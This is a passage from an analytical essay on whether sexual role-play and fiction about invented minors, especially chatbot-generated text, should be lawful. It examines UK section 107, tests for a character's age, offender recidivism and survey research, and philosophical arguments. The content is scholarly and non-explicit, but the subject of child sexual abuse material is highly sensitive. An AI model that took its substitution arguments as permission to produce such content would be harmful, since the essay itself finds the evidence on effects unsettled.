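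That offence is section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, the day after Mastrosa's sentence, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). It was still not in force in August. It will be an offence to possess or publish a pornographic image if a reasonable person would think that:

1. the image portrays one person in sexual activity with another in an explicit and realistic way;
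2. both people are real;
3. at least one of them is under 16, or is pretending to be.

The reasonable person also considers sound or information associated with the image, but only if the defendant possesses or publishes it with the image. This avoids the American problem of the misleading box. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. Films that the official classification body has passed are generally exempt.

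Levitt said the age limit is 16 so that the offence matches the law on sexual activity. Section 107 therefore does not cover an adult who plays a 17-year-old, though a sexual photograph of a real 17-year-old is illegal. Section 106, on pornography about relatives, uses 18 for step-relatives and foster relatives. The government has also promised to review material that is illegal offline but not covered by the new offences. Levitt's examples of such material included pornography that suggests a person is under 18.

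### The objection about consenting adults

The obvious objection to section 107 is that every performer may be a consenting adult. In that case the film neither involves nor identifies a real child, and its owner is punished only because it presents someone as a child. The Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), accepts that the offence interferes with private life and freedom of expression, but argues that protecting morals and preventing crime justify this. The offence covers only portrayals of acts that would be illegal in real life, in images made mainly for arousal. The memorandum also suggests that such images could normalise abuse or lead viewers to material made with real children, though it concedes that evidence of a direct link to contact offences is "limited".

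Adults who took part in the recorded act have their own defence. If nobody in the recording was under 16 and nobody suffered non-consensual harm, they may keep it and share it with each other, but not with anyone else. The Home Office reasons that the core harm is the spread of this material into the mainstream, not someone's private copy of their own image. That is a reasonable answer for couples, but it weakens the case for punishing a stranger who keeps a copy and shares it with nobody. To justify punishing the stranger, the government has to rely on the material's effect on the viewer, and its evidence for that effect is thin.

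Under an exception in the Act, the pretence doesn't count if it would be "fanciful" to think that the performer really was a child of the kind portrayed. Parallel Parliament records Bertin reassuring "communities that have raised concerns" that the offence would not criminalise benign fantasy between people who are unambiguously adults. The memorandum gives the example of an adult who wears a nappy and pretends to be a baby, which it describes as about regression and humiliation, not the sexualisation of children. The offence is also not meant to cover someone who is clearly an adult and whose only childlike feature is a school uniform.

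This exception has odd results. An adult playing a baby is exempt, while an adult playing a 15-year-old may not be, even though the baby is younger. It also restricts adults who look young more than other adults, because a slight 19-year-old is more believable as a child than a heavily built man of 40.

Mastrosa was convicted for writing about an adult who wears nappies and acts like a toddler, yet a film of two adults doing the same would probably fall within the British exception. This is partly a difference between two legal systems, but the medium matters too. In a film, the performer's visibly adult body contradicts the pretence throughout. Readers of a novel are reminded that Lucy is an adult only when the author mentions it, and they may forget she is 18 after several pages of childlike description. A chatbot's text has the same limitation, so an exception that depends on seeing an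 adult can't simply be applied to written role-play.

Section 107 doesn't cover text, but text may still determine whether a picture is criminal. A chatbot might illustrate a sexual scene with a lifelike picture of a young adult, while the dialogue gives the character's age as 15. A user who saved both would possess the picture together with information suggesting that the person in it was under 16, or pretending to be.

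### Three characters in role-play

**A character labelled adult but written as a child.** Suppose a user gives a character's age as 22, but the character speaks and behaves like a small child in a sexual scene. The character is an adult under a stated-age test, but apparent age and Chisholm's reasoning would both point to a child. The case is harder when an adult character openly plays a child in a game with another adult. A court that considers the whole exchange can notice the agreement to play and the moments when the character steps out of the part, which it would miss if it considered only how the character seems during the scene. Even so, the whole-work test protects such a story only if the court gives those moments some weight.

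If a character's age is never given, a stated-age test produces no answer unless the law adds a default. If the default is adulthood, a character who is plainly a child is treated as an adult. If the default is childhood, the law covers a great deal of ordinary fiction about adults, which often gives no ages. An apparent-age test works better when the clues are strong. A character in primary school is a child, but a "student" could be eight or thirty. Considering the whole conversation may help, but a short chat offers few clues, and a court might rely on assumptions about the user instead.

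The operator's hidden instructions may also include an age for the character that the user never sees. Section 107 suggests that it is fair to judge people only on information they had. Sometimes the character has no set age, because a language model doesn't necessarily fix one before a line requires it. A court could then decide only what a reasonable reader would take from the words on the screen. In a criminal trial, real doubt about that should favour the defendant.

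A character's age can change during a scene for different reasons, and these changes shouldn't all be treated the same way. A story may follow someone from childhood into adult life and include a sexual relationship only after they have grown up. In another case, someone may relabel a child character as an adult and change nothing else. A test that uses the most recently stated age treats both characters as adults. A test that counts any mention of a lower age treats both as children, which is wrong for the first story. Judging apparent age at the moment of the sexual content separates the two cases, because the first character has grown up by then, while the second still appears to be a child.

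A line late in a scene can also lower a character's age, for example from adult to 15. Under a test that reads the work as a whole, the transcript can then present a minor throughout, even in passages that one party wrote believing the character was an adult. A fair court would therefore need to ask what each party knew when they wrote or requested each passage. Who introduced the lower age matters less, because anyone who continues the sexual scene afterwards does so knowing it.

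Each test makes mistakes in both directions:

| Test | Adults it may treat as children | Children it may treat as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | An adult character who lies about being 15 | A character with a child's body and mind whom the story calls centuries old |
| Apparent age | An adult who is small, naive or has a learning disability | A 15-year-old written as worldly and physically mature |
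| Whole work | An adult whose childhood fills the earlier chapters | A child in one short sexual scene within a long story about adults |

Stated age is a poor defence, but it still matters for a character such as a mature 15-year-old. If a story sincerely presents a character as 15, that should normally be enough to make the character a child, however adult they seem. A statement that a character is 18 should be only one piece of evidence, because it is easy to add. The New South Wales definition works roughly like this, since it covers a character who meets any one of its three descriptions. The drawback is that writers can't know in advance how much childlike description will outweigh an adult age. A writer in Mastrosa's position could sincerely believe that making her character 18 kept the book within the law.

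## Harm to real children: the causal claims and the evidence

A court or company that has decided a character is a child still needs a reason to object to a scene that involved no real child. Legislators usually say that such material leads to the abuse or exploitation of real children. This is a causal claim, so evidence can support it or count against it. But most of the research is about people who look at pictures, often photographs of real abuse, and its results may not apply to text.

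Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, set out seven harms. Ó Ciardha is a researcher at the University of Kent, Buckley used to run child safety at Google, and Portnoff works for Thorn, a child safety charity that provides services to technology companies. Their list covers only visual material:

1. **Depicting real children.** People use AI to make sexual images of past victims, or of children whose ordinary photographs they have found.
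2. **Coercion, grooming and sexual extortion.** Offenders show children such images to lower their resistance, or threaten to publish fabricated ones.
3. **Normalisation and desensitisation.** Users come to see the sexual exploitation of children as less serious.
4. **A gateway to offending.** Users move on to more extreme material or to abuse.
5. **Youth access and peer exploitation.** Teenagers make sexual images of their classmates.
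6. **Impaired protection and detection.** Police lose time working out whether a picture shows a real child.
7. **Production for profit.** People sell images, custom orders and models built to produce them.

Peer exploitation, impaired detection and the use of real children's likenesses are mainly problems with pictures. Normalisation and the gateway claim could apply to any medium, because they concern what happens in the user's mind. Grooming and profit fall between these two groups.

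### Abuse in production and in training data

Photographic abuse material is banned mainly because somebody used a real child to make it, and that reason doesn't apply to a written scene about an invented minor. AI-made pictures may still be connected to real children through training data, as the concurrence in *Anderegg* suggested. Jankowicz (2026) reports in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* that Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 instances of suspected abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion. Its makers have since released a cleaned version. Ó Ciardha and colleagues regard training on abuse images as a fresh injury to the children in them, whatever the model later produces.

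Jankowicz, who campaigns on this issue and is a victim of deepfake abuse, claims too broadly that AI-made abuse images always use actual children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a generator may learn what children look like from innocent pictures and what sex looks like from adult pornography, then combine the two. A developer could therefore remove every abuse image from the training data and still have a model that produces new ones, and her argument doesn't show what is wrong with those.

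The same objection could apply to a text model trained on, for example, the chat logs of adults who groomed real children. Those logs record abuse much as a photograph does, whereas an invented story doesn't, however repellent it is. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of either a particular model was trained on, because developers seldom publish their training data.

### Real children who can be recognised

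The harm to a child whose likeness appears in a sexual image is well documented. Victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control, even when the whole image is synthetic. In a Thorn survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes hurt the people they depict. In another, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. These surveys measure what young people believe and have heard, so they don't show how many children have been victimised in this way.

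A lawsuit filed in August 2026 shows how likeness and training data can overlap. The plaintiff, called Jane Doe in the court papers, was a preschooler when a man abused her and circulated the recordings. According to Jankowicz, she alleges that xAI's model Grok was trained on these images and now produces new images of her. Her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified AI-made abuse material that depicts her. No court has yet tested these allegations. But if the AI-made images do show her, she has been harmed whether or not her lawyers can prove that Grok was trained on the recordings.

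A sexual story about a real, named child can cause similar harm, though readers are less likely to take it as proof that something happened. If the story stays in a private chat with a model, the child may never learn of it. This harm does not arise when the character is wholly invented, so it supports a rule against basing characters on real children rather than a rule about fiction in general.

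### Police time and profit

Two of the *Anderegg* judges were concerned about the strain that synthetic pictures put on the police. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that companies don't always tell NCMEC whether AI made an image they report, which makes it harder to decide which cases are urgent. A transcript about an invented minor contains no face to identify. It could still waste police time if the user's lines read like an account of abusing a real child, because someone would have to find out whether that child existed. A plainly fictional scene wouldn't require that check.

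The profit argument also changes when applied to text, where it depends on the claim about escalation. Written material sells, as Thomas Arthur's subscription website showed, but selling an invented story doesn't reward anyone for abusing a child. It could increase demand for photographs of abuse only if readers moved on to them.

### Grooming and rehearsal

Adults use sexual images to groom and extort children. In reports of financial sexual extortion where Thorn and NCMEC could identify the offender's tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. A fabricated transcript would make a weaker threat. An adult could show a child a role-play log to make sexual contact seem normal, but ordinary pornography or the adult's own messages would serve the same purpose. In 2002 the US Supreme Court reasoned that the law should punish the groomer rather than keep material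 from every adult, and this reasoning applies to text at least as well as to pictures.

A different concern with interactive text is that a user could practise abuse through it. *Validating the Utility of the Wilson Sex Fantasy Questionnaire*, an article on men who have offended against children, describes two ways deliberate sexual fantasising might contribute to abuse. It may strengthen desire, since masturbation relieves desire at first but may increase it afterwards. It may also create "behavioral scripts", plans that a person could later act out. The article adds that researchers have yet to establish in detail how fantasising influences offending.

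The idea of scripts fits role-play better than it fits pictures, which people can look at without saying anything. A user who writes an adult's lines to a simulated child composes an approach, reads a response and adjusts the next line. Online grooming also consists largely of conversation. This is the one harm that may be worse with a chatbot than with a photograph-like image. It is plausible, but the studies of image users and doll owners did not test it.

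### How normalisation and escalation might work

According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, people who use abuse images seldom endorse abuse outright, but tend to tell themselves that the images do little harm. Synthetic material makes this easier to believe, because a user can say that nobody was hurt. In a UK survey, 40% of adults either thought AI-made abuse material was legal or weren't sure.

However, a user is right to say that no child was hurt in making a written scene about an invented minor. The belief becomes dangerous only if the user extends it to real children. A chatbot might encourage that by voicing a child who seems willing. Desbuleux and Fuss (2024), in *Child-like sex dolls*, report critics' fear that robots programmed to simulate consent could likewise teach users that children can give it. A language model can simulate consent far more fluently than a doll that speaks a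 few sentences. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending.

There are two versions of the gateway claim. In the first, a heavy user of adult pornography grows tolerant of it and looks for something more extreme. In the second, a person long attracted to children has avoided abuse images out of conscience or fear of prison, but tries synthetic ones because they seem safe and gradually loses that restraint. The evidence cited for the claim includes dark-web posts, reported by the IWF, in which some users discussed sharing AI images with other people as an intended gateway to real ones. The posts show that some offenders hope for this effect, but not whether it occurs.

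*The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper reports, includes the account of a man with more than 30,000 images and 600 videos, all cartoons or computer-generated. He said he worried about their effect on him and could see himself committing worse offences. His account deserves some weight because he had no photographic material that could have caused that effect instead. But newspapers report on people whom the police have caught, so users who never escalated don't appear, and a defendant may have reasons to present himself as worried.

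Sexual interest in children explains only part of child abuse. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that attraction to children is the main or only motive for roughly 25–50% of people in prison for abusing them. Fiction that strengthened or relieved this attraction would matter less in the other cases.

### Following offenders over time

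If the gateway claim is right, people who use sexual images of children should go on to abuse children more often than they otherwise would. The largest body of data comes from people the authorities have already caught, nearly all of them men.

*Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined the results of previous studies. Across 21 samples with 4,464 online offenders, about 12% had an official record of an earlier contact offence (one involving physical contact with a victim). In the six studies that asked the men themselves, 55% of the 523 participants admitted to one.

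The second figure counts contact offences that the men had committed by the time of their online offence. Some men begin using images only after they have abused a child, so the figure doesn't prove that images lead to abuse. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (Endrass and colleagues, 2009) points out that looking back at past offences can't show whether using images raises the risk of later abuse. To find that out, researchers have to follow people over time.

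Seto and colleagues pooled follow-up data from nine samples totalling 2,630 men. Over periods of 18 months to six years, 2.0% committed a new contact offence and 3.4% a new image offence.

*A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) updated this work with 30 samples and 25,978 people. After an average of about five years, official records showed a new contact offence for 1.5% of them. The rate was 0.6% among people whose only known sexual offences involved images and 8.8% among those who also had a contact offence. Baskurt and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the gateway hypothesis.

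The results count against the strong claim that people who use abuse images commonly progress to abusing children within a few years. They can't rule out a smaller effect. Nobody compared these men with similar men who didn't use images, so we don't know whether 0.6% is higher than it would otherwise have been. Arrest, supervision and treatment may have stopped some of them from abusing children. Only one of the studies recorded whether the men with both kinds of offence had started with images or with abuse.

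Official records also miss many offences. In the 2011 analysis, men admitted to past contact offences four to five times as often as such offences appeared in official records. If records missed new offences at the same rate, 0.6% would become a little under 3%. This is only a rough guess, because the self-reports and the records came from different men, but it suggests that the true rate could be several times higher than 0.6% and still be low.

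These findings don't directly cover fiction, because the samples consist mainly of people caught with abuse images, and the analyses give no separate results for users of drawings or stories. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*, a government summary of the 2011 analysis, notes that most tools for assessing sexual offenders assume a real victim and can't be applied to someone whose only offences involve virtual images. If photographs of real abuse rarely lead to detected contact offences, stories probably don't often lead to them either. But a story might affect its user differently, particularly if the user takes part in it.

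### Asking users on the dark web

Police records leave out people who have never been caught. Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues (2022) tried to reach them in *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*. Between May and October 2021, anyone who entered one of 179 known search terms for abuse material on certain dark-web search engines received links to anonymous surveys instead of results.

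Of the respondents in the analysed sample, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing illegal material. That includes 19% who had done so "rarely" and 10% who did so weekly or nearly every time. At some point, 58% had feared that viewing the material might lead them to sexual acts against a child or another person. How often respondents viewed the material was the best predictor of seeking contact. Among occasional viewers, 23% had done so, compared with 61% of daily viewers.

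These numbers are far higher than those in the follow-up studies, partly because they measure seeking contact online, which is different from abusing a child in person but can lead to equally serious crimes. The survey also had no question about why people sought contact.

The sample is also very unusual. The survey page was opened 108,330 times and produced 1,546 usable responses, or 1.4%. Respondents had chosen a link that said "Help us to help you", while a separate survey was available under the title "No need for help". People who feared what they might do had more reason to pick the first, which probably raised the 58% figure. The survey didn't ask for respondents' ages, so some of those who contacted children may have been teenagers themselves.

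The link between frequent viewing and contact doesn't show that viewing causes contact. A strong sexual interest in children could lead a person to do more of both. The respondents also used images and videos of real abuse, so the survey is not direct evidence about fiction.

An older survey, described by Endrass and colleagues, found nearly the opposite. Among men who identified themselves as sexually attracted to boys, 84.5% said such material "rarely" or "never" increased their desire to commit sexual acts with minors. These men may have wanted to make the material look harmless. In both surveys, how researchers recruited respondents probably biased the answers toward the reported result.

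### The substitution claim

Fiction might keep some people from committing abuse, even if it leads others towards it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues discuss a version of this argument that the philosophers Moen and Sterri made in 2018, before the current image generators existed. Moen and Sterri suggested that producing and using sexual material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that such an outlet might prevent some offences.

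The strongest case for permitting such fiction concerns a man who is attracted to children, knows that acting on it would be wrong and has never done so. He did not choose the attraction, and treatment may not remove it. Like most people, he is likely to want some sexual outlet. If fiction keeps him from looking at photographs of abuse, it spares the children in those photographs, even if he would never have touched a child himself. On this argument, a ban would remove the least harmful way of satisfying his desire without removing the desire. Fiction need not help everyone who uses it for the argument to hold, but it must prevent more harm than it causes.

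This case is stronger for text than for pictures, because a story about an invented minor shows nobody's face, can't be mistaken for a photograph and doesn't hide evidence of real abuse.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that AI-made material is not separate from the abuse of real children, because developers have trained generators on abuse images and offenders use the generators to depict real victims. They add that teenagers use these tools against one another. Both points are sound for pictures but are weak arguments against text about invented characters.

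Their other replies do apply to text. They argue that synthetic material can be as violent as the user likes and more emotionally engaging than a picture, giving chatbots as an example of the latter. This could lead users to need more over time. They also reject the comparison with supervised programmes that give people measured doses of controlled drugs, because people use this material alone and without limit. A chatbot that will continue a scene for hours fits that description well. They also say online communities can reassure users that their behaviour is normal and discourage them from seeking help. A private chat has no community, but a model that always complies might have a similar effect.

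The paper concludes that the risks appear to outweigh any speculative benefit, and that anyone who calls the material harmless needs "extraordinary evidence". It is fair to ask for evidence of a benefit before relying on it, but the claim that fiction causes abuse needs evidence too, and on that point the paper mostly describes what AI material "may" or "could" do. Its case is strong where a real child appears in the picture and much weaker on whether using the material escalates to abuse.

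They also accept that carefully controlled synthetic material might help some people avoid offending, provided it can't depict real children and isn't built from representations of them. Written fiction could probably meet those two conditions, but the output of an ordinary commercial chatbot is not carefully controlled.

### Evidence for an outlet

Supporters of substitution often point to the Czech Republic. Its communist government banned all pornography, but enforcement largely collapsed with the regime in late 1989. For most of the next two decades, pornography of every kind was easy to obtain, and possessing sexual images of children was not a crime. Reports of child sexual abuse fell sharply right after the change, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Over the same period, robbery and other non-sexual crimes increased.

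Reported abuse did fall, but it is hard to say why. A revolution changes policing, families and the economy all at once, and reports of abuse had already been declining since the 1970s. Reports also depend on what the police look for, and the rise in the 1990s may reflect a government drive against child prostitution. National totals can't show whether the people who used the material were the people who stopped offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also argue that natural experiments of this kind are difficult to interpret. The change was in the availability of pornography in general, most of it showing adults, so the Czech figures provide very little evidence about fiction.

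Childlike sex dolls are closer to role-play, because the user acts something out with an object that stands for a child and no real child takes part. In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, Harper and Lievesley (2022) surveyed 85 men who owned such dolls and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll, all recruited through online forums. In the main test, the men rated their arousal, likely behaviour and expected enjoyment in imaginary situations involving abuse, on a scale from 1 to 7. Owners averaged 2.14 and non-owners 3.00.

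Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners completed that test. When the researchers adjusted for about 20 other traits at once, they found that owners reported less arousal but expected more enjoyment. The two groups did not differ significantly in the offences they admitted to. Of those who answered, 15 of 74 owners and 16 of 102 non-owners said they had had sexual contact with someone under 16 since turning 18. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether dolls reduce interest in abuse or whether men with less interest in abuse are more likely to buy one. Only one owner mentioned preventing offences as a reason for having a doll.

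Germany banned these dolls in 2021. Desbuleux and Fuss describe interviews and survey answers from users affected by such bans, a minority of whom said that losing an outlet had raised their risk of offending. These users had an obvious interest in opposing the law, and only a few had given up their dolls. Desbuleux and Fuss conclude that current data do not indicate that the dolls increase the risk of abuse, but that only long-term studies could establish cause and effect.

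There is even less evidence on stories and drawings. Lievesley and colleagues reviewed research on fictional sexual material, including written stories, and found very little on how people attracted to children use it. Studies in related areas showed no meaningful link with sexual aggression, but these were mostly about adult pornography and adult dolls. They consider a protective effect a serious possibility and propose research to test it. In testimony excluded from the Arthur case, David Ley said that such stories make some people less likely to offend, which goes further than the review supports.

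Lievesley and colleagues also separate the content of a fantasy from the process of fantasising. Passing thoughts are common and involuntary, whereas building and rehearsing a detailed scenario is deliberate. They argue that clinicians should consider how often, how intensely and why a person fantasises, as well as what the fantasy contains. Role-play is a demanding form of fantasy because the user has to build the scene line by line. This might make it a more satisfying outlet, a more effective rehearsal, or one for some people and the other for others.

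### What is known about interactive text

Chatbot research has so far focused on other questions. Character.AI is a role-play service with more than 20 million active users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a large study of the service, examined why people create and talk to its characters, and found that companionship explains less of this than public debate suggests. These findings about motive don't show whether role-play makes a small group of users more or less likely to harm children.

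The table sets out how well the evidence supports each claim, for pictures and for text.

| Claim | Pictures | Interactive text about an invented minor |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse in production | Established for photographs | Does not apply |
| Abuse material in training data | Established for at least one major dataset | Possible if developers used written records of real abuse; extent unknown |
| Harm through a real child's likeness | Established | Does not apply unless the user bases the character on a real child |
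| Obstruction of investigators | Well documented for realistic images | Minor, and only if the text reads like a real account |
| Use in grooming a child | Established | Possible, but adds little to what an offender can already do |
| Rehearsal of grooming | Weak, because pictures don't reply | Plausible but untested |
| Normalisation | Plausible | Plausible but untested |
| Escalation to abuse | Strong version contradicted; smaller effect possible | Untested |
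| Substitution for abuse or abuse images | Plausible but unproven | Untested |

Every harm that researchers have established involves a real child or a picture. The claims that apply to written scenes concern their effect on the user, and they conflict on whether such scenes cause abuse or prevent it. A company that refused the scenes because they cause abuse, or permitted them because they prevent it, would be claiming more than anyone knows.

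Researchers can't ethically assign people to use this material, but they could get better evidence by spending several years following volunteers who are attracted to children, recording who uses written role-play and how often, and comparing what happens to them. With providers' help, they could also compare users' searches for abuse material, or their attempts to contact children, before and after a service tightens or relaxes its rules on a known date. These studies would have to protect people's privacy and would depend partly on what they chose to admit, but they would measure the effects of conversation instead of inferring them from research on photographs and dolls.

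## Arguments that such depictions are wrong whatever their effects

Research on the effects of written role-play would take years and might be inconclusive. Many people would object to a sexual scene with an invented minor whatever the research found, but they need a reason that doesn't depend on later harm. *Virtual child pornography and utilitarianism* (2004) describes the problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences and usually condemn child pornography for the harm done in making it. When no real child was involved, they must give up the belief that such material is wrong, give up utilitarianism, or find a way to reconcile the two.

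### Harm, offence and morality

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished several possible grounds for making conduct a crime. Under the harm principle, which comes from John Stuart Mill, the state may punish people for damaging the interests of others or risking such damage. Under the offence principle, it may also punish conduct that seriously offends people, if a ban would probably prevent the offence and nothing milder would. Under legal moralism, the state may punish immoral conduct even if it neither harms nor offends anyone. Under moralistic paternalism, it may stop people from corrupting their own character.

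In *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography*, Ost applies these principles to the UK offence of possessing prohibited images, which covers drawings of imaginary children. She accepts that such drawings probably cause what Feinberg called profound offence, which people feel deeply and at the mere idea that someone has the drawings in private. But they are offended because they think the conduct is wrong, not because they are its victims, and Feinberg thought that knowing what others do in private seldom wrongs the person who is offended. Passers-by have a sexual drawing on a billboard imposed on them, but keeping one in a locked drawer violates nobody's rights. Punishing its owner because other people are disgusted is therefore legal moralism, which Ost rejects.

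Moralistic paternalism also fails to justify the possession offence. The offence requires the image to have an "obscene character", which recalls the deprave-and-corrupt test in the Obscene Publications Act. But someone who merely possesses a drawing can corrupt only himself, and if he drew it, he presumably had the thoughts already. Ost does accept that people who create and distribute such images can spread harmful attitudes towards children, which would justify an offence aimed at those acts.

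Governments usually defend these laws by pointing to harm, but often write them in terms of offence or morality. For example, the prohibited images offence doesn't require a jury to find that an image endangers anyone. Jack Straw, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the law should cover what the public regards as "obscene, objectionable and extremely pornographic and corrupting". American obscenity law and the Australian test of what offends reasonable people don't require harm either.

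Even the UK offence for photographs and pseudo-photographs relies on a moral test. Gillespie, in *Child Pornography*, explains that an image is indecent if it offends recognised standards of propriety. When the age limit was 16, a photograph of a child in sexual activity generally recorded a crime. Parliament raised the limit to 18 in 2004, so the offence now also covers photographs of 16- and 17-year-olds doing things that are legal. Gillespie suggests that the main concern was how long such a photograph lasts. That concern is about the real teenager in the photograph and doesn't apply to an invented one.

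*Stanley v. Georgia* and the Swedish manga ruling come closer to Feinberg's view, since both protected people who merely possessed the material.

The legal scholar Hadeel Al-Alosi concludes that offence and moralism support bans on fictional material, including bans on possession, better than the harm principle does. That fairly describes how many of these laws work, but it justifies them only to someone who accepts that the state may punish immorality. *Criminalising fictional child abuse material* (2017) argues that governments may stop people from spreading material that glorifies abuse, but that Australia goes too far when it punishes people for imaginative works they made themselves and kept private.

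A company can act on weaker grounds than a legislature because declining to write a scene doesn't imprison anyone. Disgust alone is still a poor guide, because homosexuality and racial equality have also offended many people, as the legal academic John Danaher points out in *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (2019).

### Degrading children and eroticising inequality

The philosopher Neil Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, reviewed the evidence that virtual material harms children and found it inconclusive at best. He nevertheless argued that the material is not harmless:

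1. Child pornography, real or virtual, necessarily presents inequality as arousing.
2. In a sexist society, presenting inequality as arousing contributes to the subordination of women.
3. Virtual child pornography therefore does harm even if it never leads anyone to abuse a child.

This argument condemns the material for what it does to women. According to *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2022), the philosopher Stephanie Patridge objected that this can't be what troubles people, because their concern surely has something to do with children. She also denied that the material harms children as a group, because society has no accepted norm of treating children as sexual, whereas it has one for women.

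Montefiore and Formosa reply that such norms may exist, and cite the sexualisation of teenage celebrities and the popularity of pornography that infantilises women. They concede that these examples show acceptance of attraction to adolescents past puberty, not to younger children. Their reply is therefore stronger for a 16-year-old character than for a six-year-old, although most people would find the depiction of the younger character more objectionable.

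Levy's premises have other problems. A scene between two invented 16-year-olds may involve no inequality, while much erotica about adults does, including any story about an employer and a servant. His claim about women is also about effects, though on a whole society rather than one user, so it needs evidence too.

Another version of the argument does not depend on effects. Three of the Canadian judges in *Sharpe* thought that child pornography degrades children whoever wrote it and whether or not the child is real. This might answer Feinberg's point about private conduct, because he made an exception for conduct such as racist mockery at a private gathering. A member of the mocked group who learns of it can reasonably feel wronged, not just shocked. If sexual fiction treats children in general as objects for adult use, then children, and perhaps adults who survived abuse, may have the same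 kind of complaint.

The user has usually chosen the character because she is a child, so her belonging to that group is what makes her arousing. This is one reply to the objection that a private fantasy, unlike racist mockery, is about one character and may express no opinion of anyone else. It seems enough to support moral criticism, but it is less convincing as a reason to prosecute someone over a transcript that nobody else will read. The argument applies with more force to a provider whose model would produce such scenes for millions of people, since the provider would be offering the sexual use of children as ordinary entertainment. The provider could refuse out of respect for children without having to predict what any user might do.

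### What enjoyment reveals about character

Some critics argue that enjoying such material gradually makes a person worse, which is another prediction about effects, in this case on the user. Patridge (2010), in *The incorrigible social meaning of video game imagery*, thinks this argument also misses what people object to. If a friend cheerfully told us that she had simulated sex with a child in virtual reality, we would conclude that she was already a worse person than we had thought, rather than mainly worry that her character might deteriorate.

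The philosopher Berys Gaut gives a general argument for such judgements. He argues that the pleasure people take in fictional events is real, so taking pleasure in fictional cruelty is a fault, just as it is with actual cruelty. Patridge thinks this argument is too broad, since a person can enjoy a game about the Mafia without approving of organised crime. She allows that sexual pleasure may be different, because it is very hard to imagine someone enjoying simulated sex with children without having some sexual interest in children.

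An attraction that a person never chose isn't obviously a moral failing. Danaher discusses Moen and Sterri's version of this objection. They argue that a man attracted to children who turns to a substitute that can't be hurt shows concern for real children, and that this is evidence of good character.

Danaher gives three replies. The first is that the defence covers only people with paedophilia, who are a minority of those who offend against children or fantasise about them. The second is that whether using a substitute shows good character depends largely on whether it makes the person more or less likely to seek out a child. The third is that choosing a lesser wrong doesn't make it good, since beating someone up is better than killing them but still reflects badly on the attacker. The third reply assumes that using the substitute is wrong, which Moen and Sterri dispute. The second is reasonable,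 but judging character would then require the same missing evidence about effects.

Litska Strikwerda, whose work Danaher also describes, judges the activity rather than the desire. She argues that sex at its best is mutual and consensual. Masturbation lacks those qualities, but she considers it tolerable because it doesn't endorse ignoring consent. She thinks using computer-generated child pornography does endorse it, because a child can't consent. Her inference from using the material to endorsing disregard for consent is weak. A man who uses fiction because he refuses to touch a child is acting on a belief in consent, whatever happens in the fiction.

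Arguments about character support moral criticism of some users, particularly those who treat the abuse of children as harmless fun. They support a criminal ban only if character is a legitimate concern of the law. They are also of little use to a company in judging individuals, because it can't tell from a request whether the user is aroused, curious or writing a novel. A company could still decide not to supply something whose main use is to gratify a sexual interest in children.

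### Social meanings that a user can't set aside

Patridge's own theory is meant to answer the player who says "it's only a game". Danaher restates it in an earlier article, *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, and its main steps are:

1. Some representations have a social meaning that nobody can reasonably deny.
2. That meaning limits how a person can reasonably interpret them.
3. Someone who enjoys such a representation as if it lacked that meaning shows poor moral sensitivity.
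4. Except in unusual cases, this reflects badly on the person's character.

Patridge calls these meanings "incorrigible" because they are very hard to overturn. Her main illustration is a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. In the United States the image is a racist insult because racists have long used pictures like it to demean Black Americans, and an artist can't remove the insult by claiming to have meant a compliment. She applies the same reasoning to a 1982 video game that rewards the player with the rape of a Native American woman. A player who treats the scene as random imagery ignores a history of real oppression and fails to show solidarity with its victims, even if that player isn't racist or sexist. Most games about shooting space aliens have no such connection to real injustice.

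It isn't clear that Patridge's theory of social meaning explains what is wrong with sexual depictions of children. In her theory, an image usually gets its fixed meaning from the systematic oppression of a group. But she says the wrong in depictions of children may not depend on social facts at all, because anyone who enjoys the thought of sex with very young children has a flaw of character. This is the argument from character again, and social meaning adds little to it.

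A defender could repair the theory by pointing to a history that does concern children, since abusers have often excused themselves by claiming that the child was willing. A role-play scene that presents a willing child repeats that excuse, much as the cartoon repeats an old insult, and the user can't change its meaning by labeling the story fictional. This version of the theory would cover many of the scenes that a compliant chatbot might write, though not all of them.

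The theory also allows for serious work. Patridge accepts that a Black artist could use racist imagery to attack racism, and she holds that anyone who uses sexualised imagery of children has to work to undermine its meaning. Yvan Godbout's novel, which was meant to horrify readers, could meet that requirement.

Patridge argues that game designers have a moral duty to understand what their imagery means in every culture where they sell it, though she doesn't propose a ban and allows that a game with objectionable content may still be worth playing. A company whose chatbot serves users around the world seems to have the same duty, so her theory supports the company's refusal more directly than a prosecution. Danaher adds that players bear more responsibility than readers because they help create the representation each time they play. Chatbot users do this too, since they write part of every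 scene.

### The gamer's dilemma

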